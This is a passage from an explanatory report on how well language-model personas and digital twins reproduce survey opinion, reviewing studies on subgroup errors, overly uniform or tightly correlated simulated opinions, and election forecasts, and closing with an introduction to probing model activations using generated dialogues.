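In the Korean test, the agents' opinions differed from the panel's before any discussion began. This can happen whenever a prompt describes the speakers but leaves their stances open, because the model then chooses each speaker's stance. The main evidence on how well models choose comes from surveys. Pollsters have asked thousands of people about abortion, immigration and euthanasia and recorded their party, age, race and religion, so a researcher can check whether a model given a persona answers as that group does. Multiple-choice answers reveal little about arguments, though, so a model could give every persona the correct stance and still write reasons that no real supporter would give.

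### Measuring the error

In the usual design, a researcher generates a silicon sample and compares the share of personas choosing each answer with the share in a survey of real people. Over K questions,

average error = (1/K) × Σ |generated share − survey share|

measured in percentage points. Subgroup error applies the same formula to the members of one group, such as Republicans. Researchers also measure the spread of answers within a group, for example by the share of members who do not give the group's most common answer.

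A small overall error can hide large subgroup errors. In Yi's Gallup figures, 79% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported legal euthanasia. If the public were split equally between the two parties, overall support would be 70%. A model that estimated 95% for Democrats and 45% for Republicans would get the overall figure right but be off by 16 points for each party. Estimating 70% for both parties would be off by only 9 points for each.

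The same output also exaggerates the gap between the parties (50 points instead of 18) and understates disagreement within them. For a yes-or-no question, the share of total variation explained by party is the squared distance of each party from the average, divided by p(1 − p), where p is overall support. That share is about 4% in the poll (0.09² / 0.21) and about 30% in the model's version (0.25² / 0.21).

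Many of these tests follow *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which compared models' answers to Pew survey questions with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. Its alignment score is 1 − W, where W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other. The models matched the views of some groups poorly, including older adults and widowed people, and telling a model to answer as a member of a group did not remove the mismatch. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the questions and the score.

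### Accurate totals and inaccurate groups

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in the unfinished draft *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested models on 30 policy questions about abortion, guns, health care, immigration, the environment and trade. The questions came from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of more than 17,000 Americans. Each model received respondents' demographic details, party and ideology, and answered as each respondent. The abstract gives the number of models as 18, but the draft's tables list about 30. The table gives the errors of six of these models in percentage points.

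| Model | Median error, everyone | Largest error, everyone | Median error, Democrats | Median error, independents | Median error, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 38.3 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 27.6 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.9 | 31.1 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 61.2 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
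| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7 | 38.9 | 11.8 | 21.2 | 23.9 |

For Gemini 3 Flash, the typical error was under 7 points for the whole public but 20 points for Democrats and 33 for Republicans. Errors that large can average out to under 7 points only if many are in opposite directions, as in the euthanasia example. Republicans had the largest median error in every model except GPT-5 mini.

Shor and colleagues also placed each respondent on a single scale based on all of their answers. In 26 of the 27 models they analysed this way, generated Democrats and Republicans were between 22% and 324% further apart than real ones. The models' answers depended heavily on party, so a generated Republican tended to hold all the Republican positions.

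Most of these models are small or cheap, and much stronger ones existed by late 2026. Weakness may not be the main problem, however, since GPT-5 mini had a slightly larger median error than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several years older. The choice of survey also favoured the models. Shor and colleagues used the 2021 survey because that was the last year they were reasonably sure every model's training data covered.

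Companies often recommend generated respondents for groups that are hard to reach, but Shor and colleagues conclude that accuracy deteriorates for such groups, using Black Republicans as their example. Their figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo only partly support this. The average error was no larger for Black Republicans (26.9 points) than for white Republicans (29.0 points). But the model predicted the majority's side correctly on only half of the questions for Black Republicans, compared with 83% for white Republicans. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so its estimates of their opinions are also uncertain by several points.

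In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) built digital twins from profile information and compared their answers with the results of high-quality polls. The twins gave poor estimates of public opinion, especially for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, adds that generated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

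The Pew Research Center accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more closely, but holds that asking real people would still be a core point of polling. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a group's members have an authority about their own lives that a simulation lacks.

In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) tested three leading models' personas against ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on subjects from health and crime to politics and values. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average, which ignores differences between groups. A pollster who already has that average would therefore do better to use it for every group than to use the models' group answers. A researcher who has no survey doesn't have the average, so the result doesn't show that generated answers are worse than nothing.

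Errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Ratto also found that the models shrank group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. On certain questions, differences in reported access to services disappeared. A simulated patient on a low income might therefore describe the same access to end-of-life care as a wealthy one, which would matter in a dialogue about euthanasia.

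### Near-unanimous groups

If 70% of a group takes one side of a question and the rest take the other, two members picked at random will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If a model puts 95% of the group on the majority side, two simulated members will disagree 9.5% of the time. A researcher who uses the model to generate conversations between members will then see much less disagreement than the group actually has.

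Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, looked for near-unanimity in language models' answers to two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, about when the law should permit abortion and what the government should do about unauthorised immigrants. They sorted the survey's respondents into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion. They then gave GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 a persona for each group and recorded the probability of every answer.

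On abortion, more than 95% of respondents gave the same answer in 40% of the groups surveyed. GPT-4 and the largest Llama each gave answers that uniform in 80% of groups. The medium-sized Llama matched the survey at 40% and the smallest came in at 30%, but across the full range of groups both still gave more uniform answers than people did. On immigration, answers were that uniform in 30% of the groups surveyed, compared with close to 100% of groups for GPT-4 and the two larger Llamas.

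The real gap is probably bigger. The survey's 6,475 respondents average about 16 per group, and many groups must be much smaller. A group with one respondent is unanimous by definition, so the survey figures overstate how much people agree.

A common way of scoring models rewards this fault. Li, Li and Qiu measured how often a model's answer would match that of a random member of the group:

match rate = Σ pⱼqⱼ

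where pⱼ is the share of the group that gives answer j and qⱼ is the model's probability for it. For a group split 70 to 30, a perfect copy of the split scores 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that gives the majority answer every time scores 0.70. On abortion, with groups weighted by size, GPT-4 scored 0.49, while an exact copy of the survey would have scored 0.44. GPT-4 could exceed that figure only by leaving out some minority opinion, so a researcher who used the match rate to choose a model would risk choosing the one with the most uniform groups.

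Li, Li and Qiu suggest that training pushes a model towards the majority view by rewarding the answer most likely to be right. Like Wang and colleagues in their argument about flattening, they overlook that a base model does best by matching the probabilities of different answers. Post-training, which all four models had been through, is a more likely cause.

### How the wording of a persona changes the answer

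In a real survey, figures for small groups always add up to the figures for the larger groups that contain them. For women and religion, for example,

P(answer | woman) = Σ P(answer | woman of religion r) × P(r | woman)

where the sum runs over all religions. Nothing forces a language model to obey this rule, because each persona is a new prompt. Li, Li and Qiu tested whether models obey it anyway by adding one trait at a time.

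When the persona included sex, race and education, the leading answer on abortion from GPT-4 and the largest Llama was that a woman should always be able to choose one. When the persona also included religion, the leading answer became that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. In the survey, about 50% of respondents chose the first answer and 23% the second. GPT-4's match rate for women fell from about 0.5 to about 0.35 when the researchers built the estimate from the detailed personas, even though they had weighted the groups correctly.

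The answers on immigration were more consistent, but largely because nearly every persona gave the same one. Consistency between levels is therefore of little value unless the answers also differ between groups as they should. The inconsistency can be useful in practice because combining the answers of many narrow personas can give a more varied picture of a broad group than asking for the broad group directly.

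The order of the details can also matter. Shor and colleagues put identical facts about 200 respondents into 100 random orders and had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer all 30 questions each time. Support for cutting police spending ranged from 36% to 52% depending on the order. On 13 of the questions, the highest and lowest results were at least 10 points apart.

Those are the extremes of 100 runs. A typical reordering had a much smaller effect, with a standard deviation of 1.3 to 4.0 points, depending on the question. Some of that variation may be randomness in the model's answers, and repeating one order 100 times would have shown how much. Newer models may also vary less. Still, a researcher who uses a single prompt cannot tell whether its result is one of the extremes.

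Many researchers let a model write the personas too, because census tables give little beyond basic facts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested how this affects the results. They started with personas containing only facts from census data, such as age, sex, race and state. A model then added objective details such as income and occupation, then subjective ones such as political affiliation and leisure interests. In the freest version, the model wrote a complete description from the census facts alone. They produced about a million personas with six open models.

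The simulated 2024 presidential election results moved further left as the model wrote more of each persona. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and simulated their votes, the census-only personas came closest to the real result, while those with full descriptions gave every state to the Democrats. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed the same shift, although the models' training data presumably included those results. Personas with more model-written detail also preferred an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, and the musical *La La Land* to *Transformers*.

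When a model invents part of a persona's background, it also affects the make-up of the sample. Each invented life may be believable, but the collection can contain too many people of one kind. This is a particular danger for dialogues, because a writer who wants lively speakers will naturally ask the model for a life story. Argyle and colleagues avoided this problem by taking backgrounds from real respondents, so that the model supplied only the answers. Well-chosen detail can help, as *Deep Binding* found for simulated partisans, but a researcher has to check the whole set of personas, not just a few.

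### Familiar questions and direct estimates

Generated surveys do best on questions that pollsters ask often. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial reason to find fault with generated ones. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating and within 1.8 points on the generic ballot, a question about which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, the error reached 12.8 points. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* describes the same contrast in the company's first test, where the error on Trump's approval was around 4 points.

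An error of 2 points matches the accuracy of many real polls. That accuracy may come largely from memorization, however, since the news articles used to train a model include many reports of Trump's approval rating. Estimates are best for questions that real polls have already answered. Even familiarity with a topic isn't always enough, since most of the questions that Shor and colleagues used concerned long-running disputes.

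Simulating more respondents does little to reduce error. When Verasight raised the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a poll of real people chosen at random, ten times as many respondents would cut the sampling error by about two thirds. Most of the error in the simulated poll is bias that all the personas share, which a larger sample does not reduce. Using newer models or live news did not help either.

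Some opinions are nearly absent from generated responses. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* finds that, on questions allowing several answers, the model chose some options less than 1% of the time even though more than 5% of people chose them. A dialogue generated in the same way would probably have no speaker with those views.

A researcher can also ask the model what percentage of people would give each answer, without using personas. *Characterizing the Ability of LLMs to Recapitulate Americans' Distributional Responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared the two methods by putting 84 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The paper reports that asking for the distribution of answers gave consistently more accurate predictions than simulating people one at a time, cost much less, and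 reduced overconfidence.

The direct method's errors also varied more predictably across questions and groups. This may be as useful as the gain in accuracy, because a pollster could estimate in advance which answers to trust. The result fits Amin and colleagues' finding that a model can estimate a group's toxicity ratings better than one member can. A model that can estimate roughly how a group divides may still fail to reproduce that division when it simulates one persona at a time.

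Direct estimates can't replace a dialogue, because a table of percentages contains no speakers, but they could help in planning one. If a model estimates that 70% of a group supports legal euthanasia, a researcher could assign that stance to seven of every ten speakers instead of leaving the split to the personas. The dialogue would then represent the group no better than the estimate does.

Fine-tuning on survey results is another way to improve the estimates. Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on how different groups had answered past surveys. The predictions came closer to people's answers, including on surveys not in the training data. Similarly, in DEBATE, training on human discussions reduced over-convergence. Both improvements came from a large supply of human data, so they do not show that a model can do without people.

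### The 2026 Senate elections

Most of these tests use surveys that a model could have read about in training. Testing a model on an upcoming election avoids this problem. For *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight forecast 14 competitive Senate races five weeks before the vote. It drew 1,000 personas per state from a detailed breakdown of the population, adjusted to fit the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then gave the probability of each persona's vote. Verasight used preliminary returns to compare the accuracy of its forecasts with that of polling averages from the same day.

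| | Generated forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives extra weight to large misses. It also separates into two parts:

(root-mean-square error)² = (average lean)² + variance of the errors around that lean

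Removing the shared lean towards Republicans leaves the generated forecasts with a mean squared error of 8.3² − 5.7² = 36.4, or a typical miss of 6.0 points. The same calculation gives 5.1 points for the polls. The generated forecasts were therefore almost as good as the polls at ranking the races by how well each party would do, and much of their disadvantage came from leaning further towards Republicans than the polls did.

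The polls did only slightly better, correctly predicting one more winner. With just 14 races, one or two different results could have changed the size of the gap considerably. Verasight's commercial interest is also less of a concern here than in a test on past data, because the company finalized the forecasts before anyone knew the outcome.

The errors look large partly because they are measured on the margin between two candidates. If a forecast gives one candidate 2 points too many and the other 2 too few, the margin is wrong by 4. An error of 8.3 points on the margin is thus about 4 points on a candidate's vote share, which is smaller than the typical errors on policy questions in Shor and colleagues' study. Verasight describes elections as arguably the best case for the method. Party predicts votes very well, and the personas already contained a lot of information from real voters and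 surveys.

Verasight also compared the differences between demographic groups in its generated opinions with those in the CNN Voter Poll. The generated differences were mostly in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.79, but they were too small. Errors were largest among young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. THESEUS similarly pulled every party group towards an even split. Its error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, compared with 6.6 for the public as a whole.

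These compressed differences seem to contradict the exaggerated ones that Pew found. The technology site Futurism also reported that GPT-4o mini overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump by 15 points. The conflict may come from how researchers turn a model's output into a percentage. Suppose a model gives every young persona a 60% chance of voting Democratic and every older one a 45% chance. Averaging the probabilities, as Verasight did for the Senate races, gives a difference of 15 points between the age groups. Recording only the likelier vote for each persona gives 100% and 0%, a difference of 100 points.

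This can't be the whole explanation, because Li, Li and Qiu also worked with probabilities and still found near-unanimous groups. Ratto's results suggest that the topic and the model matter too, since models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question. Researchers therefore can't correct a simulated debate by moving every group a fixed distance towards the middle or away from it.

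Verasight has also generated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, whose results were still unpublished when the company reported on the Senate races. Once published, those results will show how accurate the same system is on more than how people vote.

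## Whether individual answers and the links between opinions are reproduced

Even if a silicon sample matched a real survey on every question, it could still combine the answers wrongly within each person. Suppose 100 people answer two yes-or-no questions, one about legal euthanasia and one about stricter gun laws, and 50 of them support each proposal. The correlation between the two answers is then

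r = (support both × support neither − support only euthanasia × support only gun laws) / (50 × 50)

Imagine that 100 people are asked about two proposals, the first on euthanasia and the second on gun laws. If 30 support both, 30 support neither, 20 support only the first and 20 support only the second, the correlation between the two opinions is r = (900 − 400) / 2,500 = 0.20. If 48 support both, 48 support neither, two support only the first and two support only the second, r = (2,304 − 4) / 2,500 = 0.92. Each proposal has 50% support in both cases, so the totals alone don't show that 40 people have mixed views in one case and only four in the other.

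It is often hard to guess from the content of two opinions whether the same people will hold them. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) gives the example of gun control and reproductive rights, which seem unrelated. Political scientists call the strength of the links between people's opinions "constraint". According to research cited by Bang, Kim and Min (2026) in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, constraint is fairly weak in the general public. Most people form opinions issue by issue, and ideological consistency is found mainly among those who follow politics closely.

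### Opinions that fit together too well

Political scientists who tested ChatGPT in 2023 found that its average answers were roughly right, but that it often misrepresented how answers varied with people's characteristics. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the profiles of 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies and asked it to rate, as each person would, how warmly they felt towards groups such as Muslims, liberals and the two parties. Its average ratings all fell within one standard deviation of the human averages, which is a loose standard, but the ratings varied less than people's did. The researchers also estimated regression coefficients, which show how much a rating differs with one characteristic, such as age or party, when the others stay the same. Of the coefficients from ChatGPT's answers, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those had the opposite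 sign, so about 15% of all the coefficients would have misled a researcher about the direction of a relationship.

That model is now obsolete, but the problem is not. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared personas run on 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, using 52 questions about attitudes. They measured constraint in two ways:

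- **Share of variance on the first principal component.** This component is the single scale that captures as much as possible of the differences between people's answers. With two questions and a positive correlation, its share is (1 + r) / 2, which gives 60% when r is 0.20 and 96% when r is 0.92.
- **Effective dependence.** This builds on the determinant of the table of correlations, a number that is 1 when no answers are linked and 0 when some answers completely determine another. With two questions it is 1 − r², or 0.96 and 0.15 in the same two cases.

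Opinions were substantially more tightly linked in the models' personas than in people. When Barrie and Cerina controlled for demographic traits, the links weakened much more in the models than in people, so those traits explained more of the models' links. The models overemphasised the main dimension of opinion and missed smaller patterns, which in a real public might include being left-wing on taxes but conservative on abortion.

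Bang and colleagues measured the excess in three American surveys. They gave three models each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The models' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme on every measure, which suggests that stronger models will not solve the problem by themselves. But GPT-6.1 Sol gave all of a persona's answers in one call, while the researchers read the other two models' answers from their probabilities for each question. Some of its excess may therefore come from the format.

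### Earlier answers in the prompt

Models can exaggerate the correlations between answers, especially when they generate several respondents in one output. Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, generated answers for 2,000 profiles from the European Social Survey, either one respondent at a time or ten in a single output. The average strength of the correlations was 0.19 among people, but 0.36 for both Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B when they generated one respondent at a time. With ten per output, it rose to 0.46 for Qwen and 0.60 for Llama.

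Generating ten respondents together also brought the distribution of answers to each question slightly closer to the human distribution. A researcher who checked only these distributions would therefore have chosen the method that distorted the relationships between answers more.

To test whether earlier answers caused the distortion, Robinson gave Qwen nine respondents' levels of trust in parliament and in the courts and had it write the tenth respondent's answers. In one version, high trust in parliament went with high trust in the courts. In another, the same numbers were paired the opposite way. Across many repetitions, the correlation between the tenth respondent's two answers was 0.985 after the first version and −0.647 after the second. The profiles were identical apart from their ID numbers, so the model took the relationship from the supplied answers.

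Separate calls reduce this influence but leave much of the excess correlation. Robinson's correlations were still nearly twice as strong as people's when the model answered for one respondent at a time. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, put every question in its own call, with no record of the persona's other answers. They built 14,000 personas from real respondents in 28 European countries and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini 15 questions about trust, immigration, religion and other subjects. They then estimated the number of independent dimensions along which the answers varied. This number would be 15 if no two answers were related and 1 if each answer determined all the others. It was nearly ten for people and about five for both models.

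Adding randomness to a persona's answers can weaken the excessive correlations between its opinions, such as those on gun laws and euthanasia. But it also makes the persona more likely to change its answers from one day to the next, whereas most people give the same ones. Bang and colleagues tested higher randomness, instructions not to follow a single party line, and longer life stories. With these changes, personas on Qwen were 33% to 59% as consistent as people who answered the same questions ten days apart. When the researchers forced the personas to be consistent, the correlations became too strong again.

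Their alternative gives each persona stable differences from others in its party. A program randomly assigns each persona a level of interest in politics, a set of personal values and, on some issues, a stance more liberal or conservative than is usual for people with the same general politics. Personas with less interest in politics get more of these unusual stances, in line with research on real voters. The researchers then adjust the answers to fit published survey results for each party. In one survey with Qwen, unrelated opinions were 1.10 times as correlated as people's, and consistency reached 95% of the human level. The gains on GPT-6.1 Sol were only partial.

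This seems like the right kind of fix for simulating a public, because it puts the variation between people, where most of it belongs. It can't help predict a particular person, since the departures are drawn at random.

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends that evaluators should count it as a failure when the structure in model-generated data is cleaner than in human data, even though tidy results can look like a success to a researcher hoping for clear patterns.

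### Digital twins

A digital twin should do better than a demographic persona, because its prompt contains details that distinguish one person from others of the same age, race and party. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and their views on social issues, and based follow-up questions on their answers. The participants also filled in surveys and repeated them two weeks later. The researchers put each person's transcript into a prompt and told a model to answer as that person.

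In the original version of the study, the twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did after two weeks. The 2026 revision uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and reports the share of answers that each method got exactly right:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Everyone gives the sample's commonest answer | 59.3% |
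| Persona with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographic facts were hardly more accurate than giving everyone the same answer, while the interview added nine points. Although Park and colleagues had removed survey questions that nearly duplicated an interview question, the transcripts still contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. A twin's answers therefore partly repeat what the person has already said, which is useful but less impressive than prediction.

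The richer prompts also weakened the correlations between opinions. The average correlation between two survey answers was 0.36 for demographic personas, 0.21 for twins with both interview and survey, and 0.12 for people, so even the best twins' answers were nearly twice as correlated as those of the people they represented. The first principal component accounted for 43%, 24% and 14% of the variance, respectively. Three of the study's authors have since founded Simile, which develops such simulations, though they had designed the study and collected the data beforehand.

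Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, released a public dataset for building twins. They surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves, with 500 questions covering personality, reasoning, economic preferences and demographics. For questions answered on a scale, they calculated accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

On questions left out of their prompts, the twins' average accuracy was 72%. People who answered the same questions twice reproduced their own answers with about 82% accuracy, so the twins' accuracy was 88% of that.

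### High accuracy and low correlation

Later studies with the same panel had much less encouraging results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the Twin-2K-500 participants to 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and had their twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, answer the same questions. They preregistered the studies and 164 outcomes.

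| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| Demographic facts only | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

The accuracy is slightly higher than in the first test, yet the twins' answers barely distinguished one person from another. Suppose 80% of people say yes to a question. A program that answers yes for everyone is 80% accurate, but it doesn't identify who said no. Accuracy therefore depends largely on predicting the usual answer. The correlation here is calculated across people on the same question, so it rises when people who give higher answers than others have twins that also do so.

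Peng and colleagues give an example in which two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. A demographic persona answers 3 for both, while twins with full information answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point for each person, but only the twins put the two people in the right order. On one real outcome, the full prompt raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 89% to 91%.

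Dividing accuracy by people's own repeatability makes twins look even better, but it raises the scores of methods that use no information about the individual by the same proportion. In Park and colleagues' revised study, the best prompted twins reached 92% of human repeatability (72.8 / 79.5). Predicting the most common answer for everyone would have reached 75%. A company that advertises a twin as "90% as accurate as the customer" should also have to report the score for predicting the most common answer.

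Researchers calculate correlations either across people for one question or across questions for one person, a distinction made in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026). The second kind can be high even for a twin of a stranger, since most people rate honesty above cruelty. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues' original study calculated its correlation across questions, which partly explains why it was so much higher than 0.20.

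But the measure doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Peng and colleagues' twins gave answers closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Park and colleagues ran a similar check on 200 participants in their revised study and found the reverse for twins given an interview and survey. These twins agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. The studies used different models, but Peng and colleagues saw no real improvement from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, and their best set-up reached a correlation of only 0.23. A likelier reason is that Park and colleagues predicted social attitudes from interviews and surveys on related subjects, while Peng and colleagues predicted reactions to new situations largely from personality and reasoning tests.

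The correlation is also low partly because people's answers are hard to predict. For comparison, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 participants' answers to each new question, along with everything in their twins' prompts. Its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had seen no answers to the new questions, matched that model when it was trained on about 180 participants. A correlation of 0.20 is respectable given what the prompts contained, but a poor basis for statements about individuals.

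The twins did a little worse on contested topics than on average. Correlations were lower for political outcomes and for questions where one answer was more socially desirable. Accuracy was highest for people with moderate political views, so the twins did less well with the committed partisans a researcher would most want for a debate.

### The typical answer for a profile

Suchecki and Florès explain well why generated respondents can do well on totals and badly on individuals. In their account, each real answer has a part typical of people with the same profile and a part particular to that person. They estimated the typical answer from 31 facts about each respondent, including 21 personal values, and compared it with the models' answers. The models' answers correlated with the typical answer at 0.55 to 0.59, while real people's answers correlated with it at only 0.44. The correlation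 between the models' answers and those of the actual respondents was only 0.26 to 0.28.

The profile explained about 19% of the variance in people's answers. A perfect estimate of the typical answer for each profile would therefore correlate with the real answers at √0.19, or about 0.44. No model given only the profile could be expected to do much better, so the models' correlation of 0.28 is about 60% of what was achievable. The more serious fault is that the models' answers depended too heavily on the profile. The variance it explained in their answers was 0.47 to 0.62 times the total variance in people's answers, more than twice the 0.19 it explained in people.

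Asking a model the same question several times for each persona does not recover the differences between individuals, because it mostly gives the typical answer again. When GPT-5 mini answered the same questions three times for 1,000 personas, the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation in people's answers that their profiles did not explain.

A person's opinions on other issues might reveal more than a profile does. Ku, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), using a survey taken after Taiwan's 2024 elections. They gave three open models a respondent's answers to 28 questions and five demographic facts, and had them predict that person's answers to 14 others. The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, was right 52.1% of the time without training on the survey. Giving everyone the most common answer scored 46.6%, and a random forest, a conventional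 prediction method trained on about 960 respondents, scored 58.3%.

Ku and colleagues note that the language model reached about 90% of the random forest's accuracy. Always predicting the most common answer reached 80% of that accuracy, so it is fairer to say that the model achieved nearly half of the random forest's improvement over this baseline. The model also had some help from human data, because its prompts included the overall distribution of answers to each question.

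The three models' accuracy varied widely by topic. On average, they correctly predicted 67% of answers about which party would best improve welfare, a question closely tied to party loyalty. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, they correctly predicted 23%, compared with the random forest's 56%. Ku and colleagues think the question's 11-point scale makes answers hard to predict, but the random forest's predictions used the same scale. The models did worst on this question, which covers the issue a simulated debate about Taiwan would be most likely to feature.

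### One persona on several issues

Generated dialogues often move from one issue to another, and a persona's party will then tend to determine its side on each. In the example with euthanasia and gun laws, take two people who disagree about euthanasia. When the correlation is 0.20, there is a 48% chance that they agree about gun laws (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). When it is 0.92, the chance is 8% (2 × 0.96 × 0.04). In a simulated public with correlations that high, very few people who disagree on one issue would agree on another, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that such pairs are rare. Correlations are seldom as high as 0.92, even in models, so these pairs will usually be less underrepresented than in this example.

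Writing the dialogue as one script may link a speaker's opinions even more closely. Robinson's experiments used survey answers, and none of these studies tested a conversation, but the earlier lines of a script may have the same effect. Once a simulated speaker has opposed euthanasia and gun control, the model has a pattern to continue when the subject turns to immigration. A researcher can avoid some of this by asking for each persona's stance on each issue in a separate call before generating the dialogue, but Suchecki and Florès's results suggest that the stances will still be too closely linked.

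A better source for a persona's stances is the complete set of answers from one real survey respondent. If the hospice nurse from Ohio opposes euthanasia, favours stricter gun laws and wants less immigration because a real respondent did, that combination exists, and each combination will be about as common in a representative sample of respondents as it is in the public. Because the stances are still assigned, the dialogue itself is not evidence of which opinions go together.

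Twins require more caution because readers will naturally take their words for a real person's. A twin may accurately repeat what the person it models said in an interview about euthanasia. If the conversation then turns to a subject the interview didn't cover, the twin's answer will probably be close to what is typical of similar people, and nothing in the dialogue will show where the answers stop reflecting the person's own opinions.

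## Generated dialogues used to probe what a model represents

Researchers also use generated dialogues to study what happens inside a model while it reads or writes them. They may want to know whether the model represents a speaker's politics, age, or recent change of mind. Their main tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from the model's internal activations.

### How probing works

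A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. These numbers are called activations, and anyone who runs an open model can record them. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 activations per token.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish opponents of legal euthanasia from supporters. The usual procedure has four steps:

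1. Generate a few hundred dialogues, half with an opponent and half with a supporter. The stance in the prompt serves as the label.
2. Run each dialogue through the model under study and record the activations at one layer and one token. Researchers often choose the last token, because its activations can draw on everything before it.
3. Fit a linear classifier to most of the dialogues. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

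   P(opponent) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

   where x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the dialogues left out of step 3.

The classifier's weights define a direction in the space of activations, with opponents towards one end and supporters towards the other. Researchers prefer a simple classifier because a complicated one could compute the answer itself, so its success would be weaker evidence about the model. They can also push the activations along this direction while the model writes, a technique called steering, to see whether the output changes.

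Generated dialogues suit this work because the researcher specifies each speaker's stance, which then serves as the label. With real transcripts, a researcher would have to ask every speaker for their stance or pay people to judge it, and Goyal's raters often disagreed. A researcher can also request equal numbers of opponents and supporters on every topic, so that the stance can't be predicted from the topic alone. The model that writes the dialogues doesn't have to be the one under study.

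A successful probe shows that one model's activations encode the label when it processes text of this kind. This finding about the model would extend to real opponents of euthanasia only if the generated ones resembled them, which the probe doesn't test. If the generating model writes every opponent as a worried doctor, the probe may detect worried doctors rather than opposition to euthanasia.

### Users' traits in role-played conversations

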